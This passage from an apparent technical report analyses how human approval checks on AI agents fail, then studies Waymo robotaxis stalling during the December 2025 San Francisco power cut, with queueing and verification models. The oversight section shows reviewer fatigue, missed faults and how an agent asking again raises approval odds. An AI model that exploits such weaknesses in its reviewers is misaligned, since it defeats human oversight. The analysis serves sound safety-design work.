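The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands overall, but their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured, and they had no project of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful. The result also supported a product change that Anthropic was announcing.

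In the same test, an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught six, or 5 per cent, so adding the human check would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

People do better when a request is easier to judge, but still not well enough for a proof to rely on them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. Some of the seven may have been welcome, however, since 88 per cent approved an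 unrequested call to the airport.

Another group began by setting standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

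Reviewing an agent's finished work is no easier. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short Python tasks and an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some faults passed the automatic checks, and participants fixed only 28 of 71. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases they looked for problems beyond running the required check, but in only 35 did their tests produce evidence that could expose the fault, and in five of those they misread it. For instance, one program ignored refunds, which a test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed. Detection ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the overall rate is a poor guide to detection of other kinds of error.

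Evidence from everyday work points the same way but is weaker:

- Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes by agents. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent from the least to the most experienced stage. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of this.
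- Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage by agents. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Even a careful reviewer cannot tell from `python3 setup.py` what the script will do.

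### What a proof may assume about the reviewer

A proof can treat the reviewer in several ways, which differ greatly in how much evidence they need:

| Assumption | What the proof can establish |
|---|---|
| The reviewer may give any answer, or none | No protected action happens without an approval |
| The reviewer answers within h seconds | The system obtains a decision in time |
| The reviewer rejects every harmful request | No harmful action happens |

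The first assumption is always safe and is enough for the release agent's guarantee that executions never exceed approvals. The third contradicts every measurement above.

A proof could instead use a measured detection rate, as the probabilistic models do, but the rate changes with the task and the number of earlier prompts. The chance that the reviewer catches every harmful request also falls if the agent can ask again. Suppose a reviewer rejects a harmful request 90 per cent of the time and judges each repeat independently. After ten requests, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. Some effects therefore need a rule that no approval can override.

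*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing reviewers by planting known errors among the requests and measuring how many they catch. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review the output of AI monitors at leading AI companies.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more people. Software can enforce this limit, but it cannot ensure that reviewers pay attention. Requests above the limit have to wait, so the second assumption, that an answer arrives within h seconds, also needs a bound on how many agents can ask for help at once.

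## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark while hundreds of Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets. So many taxis requested help from remote staff that responses were delayed. Some stood in the road while they waited, and a few blocked emergency vehicles.

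### From noon to the suspension

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns to cross. Sometimes it asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these assistants only answer requests and do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The car's software can reject their advice.

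The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services. The exception is the time of the mayor's message, which comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars cross them without notable trouble |
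| about 3 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, and it starts calling cars back to the depot |
| about 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers take longer |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the withdrawal of its cars |
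| next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), so they could handle a dark signal in most cases. The weak point was the cars' requests for confirmation. At a conference in January, Waymo's lawyer explained that the company had designed the cars to lean towards asking, as a precaution early in their deployment (CPUC, *Reporter's Transcript*, 2026). This had worked in smaller outages, but that was poor evidence that it would work in a large one.

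The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, among 829 cars that drove there at some point between noon and 11 p.m. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car continued by itself. After the other stops, about 60 in all, people had to retrieve the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both mistake the number of stops for the number of cars when they mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

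The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars held up by dark signals. It also doesn't show how long the stops lasted beyond two minutes. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Lost messages may also have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A waiting car cannot distinguish a lost request from a queued one.

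### Safe for whom?

When a driverless car cannot complete a trip, it ends the trip in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may stop in its lane, pull over or return to a depot. A car waiting for confirmation has not ended its trip, so it may not formally be in this condition, but it still blocks the lane.

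The definition covers crashes but not delays to other people. A stopped car cannot drive into crossing traffic, which protects its passengers. But SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At the January conference, Waymo's lawyer had said that its cars stopped in front of emergency vehicles only briefly. Neither side has published logs that would settle the disagreement.

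Whether a stop is a protective state therefore depends on where the car is and what else is happening:

| Where the car stops | What the stop prevents | What it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| At a dark intersection | A collision with crossing traffic | A blocked lane |
| In the path of a fire engine | The same collision | A late arrival at the fire |
| On a level crossing | A collision with the car ahead | A collision with a train |
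| Before a flooded stretch of road | Driving into deep water | A traffic jam behind the car |

A car cannot avoid all these problems when it chooses where to stop, because the fire engine may arrive later. The specification also has to cover how the car gets out of the way:

`G (lane needed → F≤T lane clear)`

This property requires a car that can still move. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. The property also requires a way to tell the car to move. During the December 2025 power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

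### Proofs about stopping one car

Researchers have verified parts of the process that brings a faulty car to a stop. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System*, Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues (2021) studied a BMW system with two channels of sensors, computers, brakes and steering. If one channel fails, distributed control logic must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds. The system also asks the driver to take over, and performs an emergency manoeuvre such as slowing down if the driver doesn't respond in time.

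They used the model checker NuSMV to check the switch between channels under 48 types of failure, singly and in pairs, and found errors that they say other analyses would have missed. The requirement that the switch occur is a "will reach in time" property, but the proof assumes that designers have prevented dependent failures, in which one cause disables both channels. The published formulas don't cover whether the driver responds or where the car stops.

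Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, come closer to the minimal risk condition. In their design, a car with a fault can drive to a repair shop, pull over gently, stop quickly at the roadside or in its lane, or brake without using its sensors. They verified five requirements, including that the system never deadlocks and that it can change to a more drastic mode after a further fault. The proof makes these assumptions, among others:

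- Faults are permanent, and the car always detects them.
- The car's power supply and backup network never fail.
- Faults occur only in combinations that leave at least one way to stop.
- In the two most drastic modes, the car is "immediately in a safe state".

The last assumption did not hold in San Francisco. A car that brakes in its lane satisfies the requirements even if an ambulance is behind it.

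The formula for one change of mode is also weaker than its description. According to the description, a car heading for the repair shop must change to an emergency stop when necessary. The formula requires only that, until the car issues the stop command, it must remain possible for it to do so. This guarantees that the car will issue the command only under a fairness assumption.

An early version could deadlock. Messages about a faulty sensor filled the car's main network, so the controller could not send the command that would have dealt with the fault. The model had passed every check when the network could hold one or two messages. With room for three, the checker ran for more than ten days before it found the deadlock. The congestion problem did not appear in the smaller models, much as congestion in San Francisco had not shown up as a problem during small outages.

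### One cause, many failures

In a common-cause failure, a single event makes several parts fail, or need help, at the same time. This can make a rare combination far more likely, as with the power surge in the level-crossing example. Suppose each of 500 cars spends 1 per cent of its time waiting for a remote answer, so five are waiting on average. If the cars are independent, the chance that 20 or more are waiting at a given moment is less than one in a million. But if a power cut lasting one hour a year leaves 100 cars waiting, the chance of finding 100 waiting at a given moment is about 1 in 9,000.

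A proof for one car with one fault cannot show this, because its model leaves out the other cars and the staff who answer them. Separate proofs of the same property for 500 cars may show that each uncertain car stops and sends a request, but even together they don't show that anyone answers in time or that the street stays passable. At Braine-l'Alleud, the proofs for the two halves of the station could be combined because each half's contract specified the locks they shared. Robotaxis share streets and remote assistants, so a proof for the fleet would need contracts about both.

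Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

The power cut also weakened the robotaxis' fallbacks. It knocked out the traffic signals, congested the streets and cut power to the depots where the cars were supposed to go.

### How the queue grows

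An invented example shows how quickly an escalation path can become overloaded. Suppose 500 cars each make one request every two hours, and 40 remote assistants can each answer 60 requests an hour:

| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per car per hour | 0.5 | 6 |
| Total requests per hour | 250 | 3,000 |
| Answers possible per hour | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Growth of the queue per hour | none | 600 |

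On an ordinary day, the assistants are busy only about a tenth of the time, but during the power cut the queue starts growing by 600 requests an hour.

It cannot keep growing at that rate, because there are only 500 cars and a waiting car doesn't reach any more dark signals. If S cars are stopped, only 500 − S are still driving and making requests. The numbers balance when

6 × (500 − S) = 2,400, and therefore S = 100.

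About 100 cars are then stopped at any moment, 40 of them receiving help and 60 waiting for it. Stops last an average of 100/2,400 of an hour, or 2.5 minutes, so a typical stop would be long enough to appear in the CPUC's statistics.

The result depends strongly on how long each answer takes. If heavy traffic makes scenes harder to judge and an answer takes three minutes instead of one, the assistants can answer only 800 requests an hour. The same calculation then gives about 367 stopped cars and an average stop of more than 27 minutes. Cars in heavy traffic would also reach fewer intersections and so make fewer requests, but the stopped cars would add to the traffic.

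### What a guaranteed response time assumes

A guarantee needs the longest possible wait, not the average. Suppose that at most B cars have an open request at once, c assistants are always on duty, and no answer takes longer than h minutes. If the assistants answer requests in order, every car gets its answer within

⌈B/c⌉ × h minutes,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the worst case, all B requests arrive together and the assistants work through them in rounds of c. If all 500 cars ask at once, 40 assistants need 13 rounds, so with one-minute answers the last car waits 13 minutes. To guarantee an answer within two minutes, the company would need:

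| Share of the fleet that may ask at once | Cars | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 25 |
| 16% | 80 | 40 |
| 50% | 250 | 125 |
| 100% | 500 | 250 |

The number of assistants required depends almost entirely on the first column, which is an assumption about correlation. Without any such assumption, the company needs one assistant for every two cars, which removes much of the economic advantage of driverless taxis. The company cannot use records from ordinary days to justify a low percentage, because those records contain few events that affect the whole fleet.

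The other assumptions can fail too, because the event that triggers the requests may also cut off the assistants or slow every answer. The formula also doesn't cover messages the network loses.

Waymo has not published the figures needed to apply the formula to the December power cut. In February 2026 it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the affected area had requested help at once, and all 70 assistants had served only those cars at one minute per answer, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes. But the assistants also serve other cities, the 829 cars were not necessarily there at the same time, and the one-minute figure is a guess.

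Research on remote assistance also suggests that the ratio of operators to vehicles depends on how demand is spread. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) shows that one operator can serve several remotely driven trucks by switching away from idle ones. The best ratio depends on the fleet's size, its working hours and the level of service required. This saving disappears when all the vehicles need an operator at once. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) treat staffing a remote support centre as a trade-off between the number of staff, service reliability and the safety of the cars. Their later title, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, describes the problem in San Francisco, where many cars needed help at once.

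Operators can reduce the harm without more staff by answering the most urgent requests first. A car in front of a fire engine should come before one on an empty street. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that identifies which vehicles in a fleet are likely to need an operator's attention. But reordering requests doesn't increase total capacity, so other cars wait longer, and the bound above no longer holds for them.

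A local timeout, like the payment agent's, could instead make a car pull over if no answer arrives, however long the queue is. The car would still need a free place to stop, which may be hard to find in a traffic jam.

### Fewer requests instead of more staff

Waymo's main change was to reduce the number of requests by marking regions that have a power cut, so that cars there rely less on remote confirmation. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager said that cars at dark traffic lights in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, the 40 assistants could keep up if each car made fewer than 4.8 requests an hour.

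This is a sensible response, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals. But it removes a check that Waymo had added as a precaution, so safety now depends more on decisions made by the car's software. It also helps only with power cuts, and only after Waymo has marked the right region.

Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December, it suspended service nearly an hour after these requests surged. Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. It also said that the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. An earlier alert would help only if someone is prepared to suspend the service on incomplete information.

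City officials at the hearing said that moving disabled cars was not the city's responsibility, and Waymo agreed that too much of this work fell to emergency crews. The company promised better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems, but would not say when it would have enough capacity for faster responses. An inquiry by Senator Markey's office (2026) into seven companies found that response times and the qualifications of remote staff varied widely.

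California then announced rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

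The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic could receive the instruction in time and still be unable to leave. The rules also let the department restrict the size or location of a fleet when public safety requires it. This power may be more useful for a guarantee, because limiting the number of cars in one area also limits B, whatever causes the requests.

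The next common cause was flooding. On 18 November 2026, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not cross flooded streets. Five days later, Waymo suspended its service at 4 a.m. ahead of more storms, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). A fleet withdrawn early is in a protective state for the city as well as for passengers, because parked cars neither block streets nor add to the queue. But early withdrawal requires a warning, and an earthquake gives almost none. A representative of the city's taxi drivers raised the case of an earthquake at the January conference.
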